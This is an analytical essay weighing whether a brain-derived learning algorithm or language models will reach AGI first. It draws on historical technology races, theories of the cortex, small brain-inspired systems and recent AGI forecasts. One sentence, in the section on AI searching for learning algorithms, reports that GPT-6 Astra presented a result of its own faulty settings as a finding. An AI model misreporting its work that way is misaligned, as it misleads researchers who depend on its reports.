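The experts of 1977 were right that optical lithography had a limit, but it began to matter four decades later than they expected. People who correctly believe that language models have a limit could make a similar mistake if the models reach AGI before hitting it.

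### Ultrasound against X-rays

In 2003 Christensen and Michael Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace imaging with radiation. Ultrasound machines were cheaper and simpler, as the theory requires. King and Baatartogtokh report that X-ray tomography, which builds a picture from many X-ray views, instead improved quickly, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) then took over much of the remaining work. The head of medical imaging at a large American hospital saw "no chance" of ultrasound winning in the foreseeable future.

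Ultrasound had less potential than the established imaging methods and did not replace them. Sound waves pass poorly through bone and air, so an ultrasound scan of an adult's brain or lungs misses most of what a doctor wants to see. King and Baatartogtokh describe ultrasound as confined to special uses such as prenatal care, which is a little harsh, since cardiologists rely on it every day.

A brain-derived algorithm has an advantage that ultrasound lacked. People can already do everything that AGI requires, so a complete copy of the principles they learn by should be able to reach AGI. But engineers might copy only some of those principles and end up with an algorithm whose performance levels off well short of AGI.

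### Small disk drives against large ones

Christensen based his theory on disk drives, and in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) he compares two types from 1981. An 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes, while a new 5.25-inch drive held 10. The smaller drive also took five times as long to find data and cost four times as much per megabyte, so makers of minicomputers, the mid-sized office machines of the time, had little reason to buy it. But it weighed 6 pounds rather than 21 and cost $2,000 rather than $3,000, which suited the makers of the first desktop computers.

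Desktop sales paid for improvements. The capacity of 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50% a year during the 1980s, and at that rate a 10-megabyte drive reaches 60 megabytes in about four and a half years. The small drives were then also good enough for many minicomputers. Larger drives had improved too, but many customers no longer needed the extra capacity.

The same reasoning later failed for 1.8-inch drives. Christensen and Joseph Bower warned drive makers that they were neglecting this size, and when an executive at one of them disagreed, they told him he was making the mistake they had described. The executive was right, as manufacturers eventually stopped making 1.8-inch drives, while 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch models survived. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, adds that other researchers of the disk-drive industry found evidence against the theory's basic predictions.

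Christensen's earlier distinction between changes of component and changes of architecture has held up better. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I* (Christensen, 1992) reports that new firms were at a disadvantage when the change was a better component. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (Christensen, 1992) reports that their advantage came from changes of architecture, meaning the way the parts fit together. A smaller drive, for example, was mostly a new arrangement of familiar parts.

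### Aircraft against ocean liners

The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. It made no difference to transatlantic travel, because early aircraft flew only hundreds of feet and the shortest crossing was about 1,600 miles. For sixteen years, aircraft got faster and flew further without appearing in the transatlantic records. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, averaging around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

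| Year | Craft | Average speed across the Atlantic |
|---|---|---|
| 1884 | Steamship *Oregon* | 18.6 knots |
| 1919 | Modified bomber | 106 knots |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 knots |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 knots |

AI Impacts estimates that the 1919 flight equaled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace attributes this jump to the range threshold. Aircraft had been getting steadily faster for years, but those gains didn't affect the record until aircraft could fly far enough, and then they all counted at once.

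This case fits the reply to the head-start argument better than any other. A brain-derived learner that could not yet use language would score close to zero on most tests of cognitive work, however well it learned. Once it could read, its other advantages might all appear at once. But anyone could follow aviation's progress by looking up how far the best aircraft had flown that year. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles: someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted their sudden arrival in 1957. If a brain-derived algorithm were approaching such a threshold, small systems should already be getting better each year at learning new tasks from little experience.

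Aircraft also show that the date a technology wins depends on how winning is defined. They took the transatlantic speed record from ships in 1919, but ships carried most transatlantic passengers until the late 1950s. Most studies of substitution measure market share, and by that measure aircraft won almost forty years later. The race to AGI is more like the speed record, because a single system could win it before it had any market share.

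### The conditions behind the outcomes

The table compares the individual cases on four conditions that could explain who won.

| Newcomer and incumbent | Did the incumbent reach a ceiling? | Did the newcomer have a protected market? | Could it use existing infrastructure? | Could established firms adopt it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray and optical lithography, to 1994 | No | Hardly | No | Yes | Incumbent held |
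| Extreme-ultraviolet and optical lithography | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Newcomer took the finest layers |
| Ultrasound and X-rays | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Incumbent held |
| Small and large disk drives | Yes, in size | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but many were late | Newcomer won |
| Aircraft and liners | Yes | Yes | No | Hardly | Newcomer won |

Only the first condition matches the outcome in all five cases. This is partly hindsight, because a ceiling is easiest to recognise after a newcomer has passed it. With only five cases, the match could also be luck. Still, it is consistent with the worked example, where the result depended most on whether language models can reach AGI at all.

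Forecasts of the limits of lithography failed because they treated current lenses, resists and customers as permanent. Some arguments against language models treat developers' current choices the same way, such as keeping weights frozen during use. Even limits derived from theory can be wrong. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 researchers found one that worked above 90. Other limits are real. No improvement to a liner's engines would have taken it across the Atlantic at 106 knots, because a ship has to push through water. Byrnes thinks learning by imitation limits language models in a similarly basic way. To find out, researchers would have to separate the limits of imitation itself from the limits of how developers build models today.

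Small disk drives had a protected market in desktop computers, where they could improve because 8-inch drives were too big and too expensive. A brain-derived algorithm has no obvious equivalent. Robots that must adapt to each new home and cheap devices with no connection to a data centre are possible markets, but companies are already putting language models into both. A protected market may not be necessary, though. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography took about 35 years to develop before mass production. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) reports that the work involved billions in research spending and thousands of people. Chipmakers supported it because they expected to need the technology. Leading AI companies have less reason to fund a brain-derived algorithm while language models keep improving. If Byrnes is right about the cost, small groups could make considerable progress without that funding.

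The fastest transitions in lithography were those that reused the old masks and resists. A brain-derived algorithm would probably have a similar advantage, because it could run on the graphics chips that companies already own. If it could read and write, it could also use the same software tools and serve the same customers as language models. It would lose some of this advantage if it moved data in a pattern that suited current chips badly. If it ran well on those chips while language models were still improving, the closest match among Adner and Kapoor's transitions would be the one that took seven years. Those seven years began when a superior product went on sale, so they measure how long language models might keep most of their users, not how long they would have left to reach AGI first.

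**Adoption by the incumbent.** Experts judged that established firms were unable to respond in 39% of Christensen's cases. Post offices, for instance, had neither the skills nor the freedom to build an email business. The companies that make language models are in a much stronger position because they have the chips, the money and many of the researchers who would understand a new learning algorithm. Christensen's distinction suggests that these companies should be the first to exploit the cortex's learning rule if it fits into a language model as a new component, but that a new firm would have a better chance if the rule needs a different architecture throughout.

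Even if the firms behind an old technology successfully adopted the new one, that would not save the old technology. Kodak, the leading maker of photographic film, was for a time the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market, but film still lost to digital, and Kodak later went bankrupt. Kodak would have been a strong contender among firms racing to build the first good digital camera, but its cameras would have counted as a success for digital sensors rather than film.

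### When the incumbent can help its rival

Ships were once the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic, and they took more than a week. In 1866 the steamship *Great Eastern* laid the first lasting transatlantic telegraph cable, which replaced ships for short messages. The old technology helped install the new one but contributed nothing to the idea of a telegraph. Chip-making offers a closer parallel. Engineers came up with the ideas for extreme-ultraviolet machines, but did the design calculations on computers whose chips were made by older optical machines.

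Language models can also supply ideas, as their recent mathematical proofs show, so they could help discover the algorithm that replaces them. No incumbent in these histories could do that, so past waiting times are a poor guide to how long a brain-derived algorithm will need. Language models could also prolong their own lead by helping developers find the equivalent of better lenses and resists. Companies will probably use them for that first, because an improvement to a language model is useful immediately, while a theory of the cortex might not be useful for ten years, if ever.

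## What a brain-derived algorithm still has to get through

In most of those histories, the newcomer already existed when the contest began. But nobody has yet built a brain-derived algorithm that learns as people do, so researchers still have to discover, validate and scale one.

The stages overlap, because a correct theory of the cortex may already have been published but not recognised, since nobody has tested it at a size where it would stand out. Convolutional networks were in roughly that position for 23 years. For practical purposes, discovery will be finished when someone can describe the cortex's learning rule and wiring completely enough to program them, and has evidence that favours this description over its rivals.

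### What neuroscientists know and what they dispute

Neuroscientists know much more about the brain's parts than about how those parts learn. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, checks a set of forecasts from 2014. The Allen Institute in Seattle planned to catalogue the brain's cell types, connections and responses, and its catalogues are now free to download. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European effort costing a billion euros, planned large-scale simulations of rodent and human brains and achieved little of that. Matteo Carandini, a neuroscientist, had warned that simulating every subcellular detail was "not likely to shed light on the underlying computations", and most of those details were unknown. Brain-like AGI as Byrnes describes it would copy only the brain's principles, so it wouldn't need every detail, but someone would have to know those principles.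 In *Foom & Doom 1* he hopes that researchers won't work them out until there is a much better plan for making such a system safe.

Neuroscientists understand one principle fairly well, and engineers found it independently. Wolfram Schultz discovered that certain midbrain neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) notes that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had separately formulated the same signal as a reinforcement learning method. Someone could likewise find the cortex's learning rule without studying a brain, and people might then disagree about whether to call it brain-derived.

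There is much less agreement about the cortex. *Brain-AI convergence* proposes that the cortex learns by predicting the outside world and reducing its errors, and that its circuits resemble a hierarchy of transformers. In Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory, each cortical column, a small repeating unit of the cortex, learns its own models of whole objects, and much of the cortex's work needs only a shallow hierarchy. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* rejects the idea that the brain directs the body by running internal simulations. Researchers even dispute whether "computing" is the right word for what brains do. Two neuroscientists and a philosopher did so in *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), a podcast episode from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter.

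These disagreements affect which approach is likely to reach general intelligence first. If the cortex works like a hierarchy of transformers, developers already have much of its algorithm, and copying the rest might add little. If Hawkins is right, language models have the wrong structure. If the critics of internal models are right, a copy of the cortex alone might not be enough, and engineers would have to give it a real or simulated body.

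So many theories survive partly because nobody knows which biological details matter. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as an on-or-off switch, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts. They ignored almost everything else about the cell, and their simplification led to artificial neural networks. Later theorists have each had to guess what to leave out, so when a simulation performs badly, its designer can blame a missing detail and keep the theory.

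### What wiring maps and brain-predicting models can reveal

A wiring map records which neurons connect to which. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. Maps like these can rule out a theory that depends on connections nobody finds. They can also suggest new predictions, as when models based on wiring data predicted that some areas of the cortex would respond quickly and others slowly. Recordings from monkeys and mice support this.

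But a map shows a brain after it has learned. Similarly, the weights of a trained language model are the result of training and don't directly show the rule that adjusted them. To work out the cortex's learning rule from wiring alone, researchers would ideally map the same tissue before and after an animal learned something. Mapping at this level of detail destroys the tissue, so they have to compare different animals, whose brains differed to begin with.

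Another approach is to train a neural network on recordings of brain activity until it can predict them. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on such "foundation models" of the brain. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink each released or began building one in 2026. The article also covers a debate in *The Journal of Neuroscience* between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

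There is good reason to expect models to predict neural activity successfully. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that different groups of neurons in the same population reveal the same collective patterns, and that these patterns recur across individuals. But this also makes the brain's learning algorithm harder to discover, because a model can learn the shared patterns without learning anything about the connections behind them, and two different learning rules could produce the same patterns once an animal has mastered a task. The recordings are also poorly suited to the problem. *POCO*, a 2025 study of neural forecasting, notes that most of this work uses short, repeated movement or decision tasks, and a few seconds of a monkey reaching for a target reveal little about how a cortex learns a trade over several years.

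Researchers could still use these models to choose experiments. They could try thousands on a good model overnight and repeat only the most informative ones on animals. That fits the summary of *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, The Transmitter's October 2026 interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term. If so, research on the cortex will probably do little in the next few years for either language models or a brain-derived challenger.

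### Monty and the household objects

A new learning algorithm passes validation when it does something useful and difficult, outside researchers reproduce the result, and its performance drops when they remove the part copied from the brain. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to cope with the physical world as well as a real animal does. No system has come close to passing. An easier test, and a more useful one for this race, would be whether a small system can keep learning new tasks for weeks without forgetting old ones.

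Monty, which the Thousand Brains Project built on Hawkins's theory, is the most serious recent attempt to turn a theory of the cortex into a working system. In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025), Monty learned 77 household objects in a simulator. It senses one small patch of an object at a time and builds a three-dimensional model from each patch's position, surface direction, curvature and colour. To recognise an object, it keeps a list of possibilities for what the object is, which way it is turned and which part is in view. Each movement adds evidence for some possibilities and against others. If the leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, Monty can move its sensor to where the mug's handle would be.

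It identified 98.6% of the objects in orientations it had already seen. That fell to 88.1% with random new orientations and noisy measurements, and to 73.1% when the team also made every object the same blue. Guessing would give 1.3%. After seeing each object from only eight angles, about 600 views across all objects, it still identified 88%, although its estimates of their orientations were off by 46 degrees on average.

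Monty learns by strengthening links between things it senses together, and each update changes only a small part of its memory, so learning new objects should do little damage to what it has already learned. The team reports that Monty's learning compares favourably with that of vision transformers, which are image-recognition versions of the transformer. For most of these comparisons, the transformer had already trained on 14 million images. But the team gave it at most 14 pictures of each object and did not train it on altered copies of them, a standard way to stretch a small dataset. The comparisons are a reasonable test of learning from little data, but a weak one of the best that existing methods can do. A leading language model of 2026 could probably name most of the objects without further training.

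Monty is brain-derived in substance, since its modules, learning and use of movement all follow a theory of the cortex. But that theory is only one of dozens, and Monty's success doesn't show that the cortex works the same way. Engineers also built in many features, including the curvature measurements and the rules for moving the sensor, and the team did not aim for biological realism in the details. The project's own staff produced all the results. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), the project's design document, describes Monty as "a simple, first-generation implementation". In the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025), Hawkins's goals for 2026 were to expand the community, build a platform and add capabilities.

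### Small puzzle solvers and a brain-like label

Another brain-inspired system attracted more attention and lost most of its biological justification within months. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million weights that learned hard Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles from about 1,000 examples of each. Its fast and slow parts were modelled on the different speeds at which the brain works. The fast part ran for several steps, then the slow part updated once, and the program read its answer from the slow part.

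*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes the work that followed HRM. One group found that the model's fast part alone did about as well as the whole system. ARC Prize's staff attributed HRM's ARC results mainly to an outer loop that repeatedly refines the answer. A successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), dropped the biological rationale, replaced the two networks with one small one, and raised accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles from 55.0% to 87.4%. Glass and colleagues then simplified TRM further into STRM, which reached 91.2%. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also reports that repeated processing, rather than the hierarchy, may explain most of HRM's gains.

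The original design's idea of working at several speeds has partly survived. When TRM's inventor merged its two internal states into one, accuracy fell to 71.9%. STRM also has a single state, but some parts of it change quickly and others slowly. With the same speed everywhere, it scored 81.9%, about nine points lower than with mixed speeds. Brains do work at several speeds, but these models are brain-derived mostly in name, because engineers had used the idea in neural networks for years and all the models learn by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights in deep learning.

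| System | Idea taken from the brain | How it learns | Result | Who tested the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monty | Columns that model whole objects through movement | Local links between sensations | 88.1% of 77 objects, with noise and new orientations | The project's own staff |
| HRM | Fast and slow levels | Backpropagation | 55.0% on hard Sudoku | Several outside groups, who mostly found the hierarchy unnecessary |
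| TRM | None intended | Backpropagation | 87.4% on hard Sudoku, 8% on ARC-AGI-2 | Several outside groups |
| STRM | None intended | Backpropagation | 91.2% on hard Sudoku, 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 | Its designers |

TRM's 8% was impressive for a model with only 7 million weights, and *ARC Prize 2025* gave it first place among that year's papers. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on the same test. The small models also need separate training for each kind of puzzle, so a network trained on Sudoku can't solve a maze. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) asks whether TRM's scores reflect general reasoning or a combination of habits learned from the dataset and extra computation during the test.

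The models were small enough for university groups to train, and outsiders needed only a few months to find out which parts of HRM mattered. If someone published a true brain-derived algorithm that worked at that size, outsiders might validate it quickly too.

### Whether chips, software and money suit such an algorithm

Scaling will be complete when a system keeps improving with more computation and experience until it matches a capable adult. Neither Monty nor the puzzle solvers have improved in this way. When Leadholm and his colleagues gave Monty more learning modules, it recognised objects in fewer steps but no more accurately. STRM does improve with more computation per puzzle, but this result is only for Sudoku. Its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 96.7% as its running time increased from half the usual length to four times the usual length, and each doubling removed roughly 40% of the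 remaining errors.

Today's chips are fastest when they do the same arithmetic on large blocks of data at once. Language models suit them well, because during training a transformer can process every token of a passage in parallel. A system that learns from its own actions has to finish one experience before it can use what it learned in the next. If it needed 20 years of experience, as an adult does, and ran at 100 times normal speed, training would take about ten weeks. That speedup is possible in a simulation, but not when the system has to wait for real customers or chemical reactions.

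Small networks can also be slower than their size suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing the same weights saves memory but doesn't shorten the sequence of calculations. STRM has 5 million weights, but it runs its network 336 times to answer one Sudoku. Monty makes small changes to scattered parts of its memory, which takes little arithmetic but may run poorly on chips designed to process large blocks of data. Engineers could write new low-level software for either kind of system, and AI coding agents would make this work much cheaper than it was a few years ago. These problems don't look permanent, but they could mean that Byrnes's guess of a single gaming card is too low.

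The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that digital computers allow a much wider range of mathematical operations than biological networks do, and that AI will advance at the pace of computer hardware while neuroscience advances slowly. A brain-derived algorithm would benefit from the same hardware once it existed, but until then, slow progress in neuroscience delays that algorithm and not language models.

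Neuroscience has far less funding than AI. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, industry invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. A neuroscience project with $50 million has less than a two-thousandth of that. Mineault reports that public funding for American neuroscience has also been unstable. Lack of money doesn't prevent validation, because a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to test a small learning algorithm. Discovery, however, may depend on experiments on living brains, which cost far more.

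### Chollet's charge against the language-model boom

François Chollet said on Patel's podcast in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. He argued that its success had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their best research and had drawn nearly everyone into work on language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisited the claim this October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

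The obvious reply is that the same boom paid for chips, software and trained researchers that a challenger could use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of 10,000 researchers worked on alternatives to language models before the boom, and 8% of 50,000 did afterwards. There would still be 4,000 people working on alternatives, with far better computers. Interest in the brain also continues. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports a citation analysis that found a real and growing connection between the two fields.

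Secrecy probably harms small-scale research less than Chollet implies, since everyone who helped correct the claims for HRM published openly. Nobody can check his estimate of five to ten years, because it depends on when another approach would have succeeded. Language models took much less of the field's attention from 2012 to 2020, and nobody came close to AGI by another route, but computers were also much weaker then. Chollet's point about talent is stronger, because 4,000 people of average ability may be a poor substitute for the few hundred best, and the companies that build language models can pay the best people more than anyone else can.

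### Whether language models will find the algorithm

Language models themselves may be the boom's most useful product for researchers developing a rival algorithm. Byrnes doubts this. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he agrees that the models will probably help researchers find the next paradigm, but he puts them in the same category as Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks.

That was a reasonable view in mid-2025 but is much harder to defend now. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The exact figure deserves some caution, because people supervised the work and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but leading even some of the research would set Claude apart from a tool like PyTorch.

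The autumn results are stronger evidence because anyone can check them. The problem 3-SAT asks whether a long list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all be satisfied at once. Computer scientists widely believed that solving it must take exponential time in the worst case. In October OpenAI's AI disproved this. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves it separately, with a core algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster guaranteed method for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the links with the smallest total weight that connect every point in a network. The method settled a question open for decades, and they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

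That same month, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of a problem that remained unsolved despite the money and fame on offer. The proof doesn't refute his argument that a simple core of intelligence could exist without anyone having found it, but it shows that AI can now succeed where decades of human effort failed. If the cortex's algorithm is hard in the same way, it may be found sooner than he expects.

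### How a learning algorithm differs from a proof

A method for finding the cheapest network must give the right answer for every possible network within a stated number of steps, and a proof can establish that it does. Nobody has an equally exact definition of learning a job as well as a person does. Proof alone can't identify the best learning algorithm either. David Wolpert showed in 1996 that all learning algorithms predict unseen cases equally well when averaged over every conceivable problem. One algorithm is better than another only because it suits the problems people actually face, and researchers have to find out by experiment which algorithms do.

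Experiments can still give an AI a measurable goal. A program could generate an endless series of unfamiliar games and measure whether a learner picked up the fiftieth faster than the first, without forgetting the others. At the mid-2025 prices used earlier, $1 million would buy about 140,000 trials of 10¹⁹ operations each. The same money would buy about 77 full-length runs if Byrnes's estimate of what a brain-like system needs is right. With that budget, language models could search through a very large number of small learning algorithms.

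The danger is that they would find an algorithm that excelled at the games and nothing else. HRM's designers got a real improvement but misidentified its cause, and an AI that tried thousands of designs would have many more chances to make that mistake. Current models are also weak at designing tests and interpreting results, the skills needed to prevent it. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for AI evaluations good enough to use, and in Epoch's trial GPT-6 Astra presented a result of its own faulty settings as a finding. A better test of Byrnes's comparison with PyTorch would be to ask models for a learning algorithm that outperforms existing ones on tasks their designers had never seen, then have outsiders run it.

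A brain-derived algorithm is harder for language models to reach than other successors. They can read every theory of the cortex and suggest experiments to distinguish between the theories, but somebody still has to record from animals and wait for the animals to learn. An AI searching for any better learning algorithm can skip this and test its ideas on a computer. The first successor that language models invent is therefore more likely to come from mathematics and trial and error than from the cortex, even if it and the cortex turn out to share principles, as reinforcement learning and the dopamine system did.

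### If a language model invents its successor

Suppose that in 2029 a company's language-model agents invent a new learning algorithm and use it to train a system that matches a capable adult across all cognitive work. If the agents themselves still fail at ordinary jobs, the head-start argument is false as stated, because the first AGI is not a language model. It is quite possible that agents could invent such an algorithm and still fail at ordinary jobs, because their abilities are uneven. A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may still be unable to master an unfamiliar job over several months. But anyone who had used the argument to predict that the leading companies would build AGI first would still have been right, and for the reason they gave.

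It would be different if the agents had done everything without human help, from choosing the problem to running a year of experiments and learning from their mistakes. Agents that could do all that would already be close to AGI. They might have reached it before the new system did, in which case the head-start argument would be true and the new system would be the second AGI. The best evidence of whether this had happened would be how much work people still had to do.

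Byrnes writes that he isn't sure he cares whether language models discover the new paradigm by themselves. He is concerned with what happens after the change, when he expects AI to be much more capable and much harder to control, whoever or whatever made the discovery. But whether language models can make the discovery matters a great deal for when it arrives. His range of 5 to 25 years assumes that people search for it with better tools, and the results of autumn 2026 are a reason to give more weight to the early end.

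## Forecasts, surveys and how earlier predictions fared

Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years is a forecast for one kind of system. Nearly everyone else who gives a date for AGI leaves the kind of system open, so their forecasts are only indirect evidence about whether language models will reach AGI first, although a very early date would leave a challenger little time. Enough past forecasts can now be checked to show what people tend to misjudge.

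### What forecasters expected in late 2026

On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%. He defines minimal AGI as an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, which covers an earlier interview. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

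Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. That means late 2028 or 2029. His definition covers the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is closer to Legg's full AGI than to Legg's minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, Legg's full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033. Legg sounds more optimistic than Hassabis, but he may expect a comparable level of AGI later.

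Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, is more cautious, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In such an explosion, AI systems do the AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether the process could go far without more chips or more real-world data.

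A regular survey of experts gives later dates. In April and May 2026, the panel surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) forecast when an AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while costing at most five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, said 2047.

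| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | AI surpasses every human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI surpasses every human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
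| Expert panel | AI outperforms top professionals at a limited cost | Median of 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

Legg's view and both of Erdil's are compatible because they concern different events. Some forecasts don't define the event they predict. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts only "AGI 2027", so nobody can mark it right or wrong a year later.

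Similar groups of researchers give very different dates when the wording of a question changes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and randomly assigned them one of two questions. One group's combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2047. The other group's forecast gave an even chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable by 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, most of that 69-year gap must come from how people react to the question.

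The panel's 2050 date also needs care, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. If the median answers are treated as one person's, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, half of the 80% chance that it arrives this century, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2058. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticizes a worse problem in an earlier round. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, but their answers were reported as probabilities. Someone certain that progress would be moderate, but who expected 30% of colleagues to call it rapid, would appear to give rapid progress a 30% chance. The 2026 question about AGI asked for a probability directly.

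### Surveys that ask about the route

In the best-known survey on how AGI might arrive, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and just over 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose AI with a physical body. If the share who chose AGI was in that range, the 76% is a percentage of roughly 150 to 260 people.

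This result is weaker evidence against language models than it looks. "Scaling up" excludes new ideas, so a researcher who expected language models to reach AGI once developers gave them a durable memory could reasonably answer "unlikely". The 76% is also a share of respondents rather than a probability, and all of them could have given the same answer while putting the chance at 40%. However, the question covered every current approach, so respondents were not simply favoring another existing method over language models.

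The panel's reasons have held up better than the percentage. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel identified weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events. Models have since become much better at long tasks, but nobody has shown one learning a job over several months.

The AAAI panel finished its work in spring 2025, only months after the first reasoning models appeared, and no later survey of similar size seems to have repeated the question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2026 what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary gives no figures for rival approaches. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of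 the most advanced AI, but they could want that whichever approach they expected to succeed.

### Two sceptical forecasts from spring 2025

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis argued in unusual detail that language models would not reach AGI. Ruthenis expected them to become useful tools while someone found a different approach, probably in the 2030s. Several of these claims can now be tested.

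| Claim in March 2025 | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models up to GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, against 0.43% for GPT-5.5 | Wrong |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, will probably fall by the end of 2025 | The best score was 40% then and 94% by September 2026 | Right, but early |
| More reasoning will probably not "solve" mathematics | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and solved many other open problems | Mostly wrong |
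| Reports of AI innovating by itself will prove misleading | Claude found the core of a new 3-SAT algorithm without human input | Wrong |
| Training on checkable tasks will not carry over well to others | Success on freelance projects rose to 41.3%, but models still design poor experiments | Unsettled |
| The current approach will not produce AGI | No model matches a capable adult at all cognitive work | Still open |

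The first verdict is a little unfair because Ruthenis was thinking of models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation, and no company has trained one. Ruthenis was right that ordinary pretraining would disappoint for a while, since OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but wrongly expected that nothing else would make up for it.

Ruthenis also wrote that if mathematics were solved, the consequences would be hard to estimate and might invalidate the other predictions. AI has not taken over all of mathematics, but it has come close enough that the essay is no longer strong evidence against language models, though its central forecast could still be correct.

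A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that spring predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. Much of its case rested on ARC-AGI-2, a test on which every model then scored below 5%. The post's author said in the comments that much higher scores would show some progress towards AGI, while low scores for several years would show slow progress. One reader replied that models might jump to high scores within a generation or two. Leading systems had effectively mastered the test within a year.

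The post also called progress in self-driving cars dismal, which was already doubtful and looks worse now that Waymo's driverless taxis work well in several cities. Its observation that AI had little clear effect on productivity has held up better. Todd (October 2026) agreed in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that large effects on economic output and employment had not yet appeared. The forecast for 2030 may still come true, but a weakness that disappeared within a year was poor evidence for a five-year prediction.

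### Optimistic forecasts that came due

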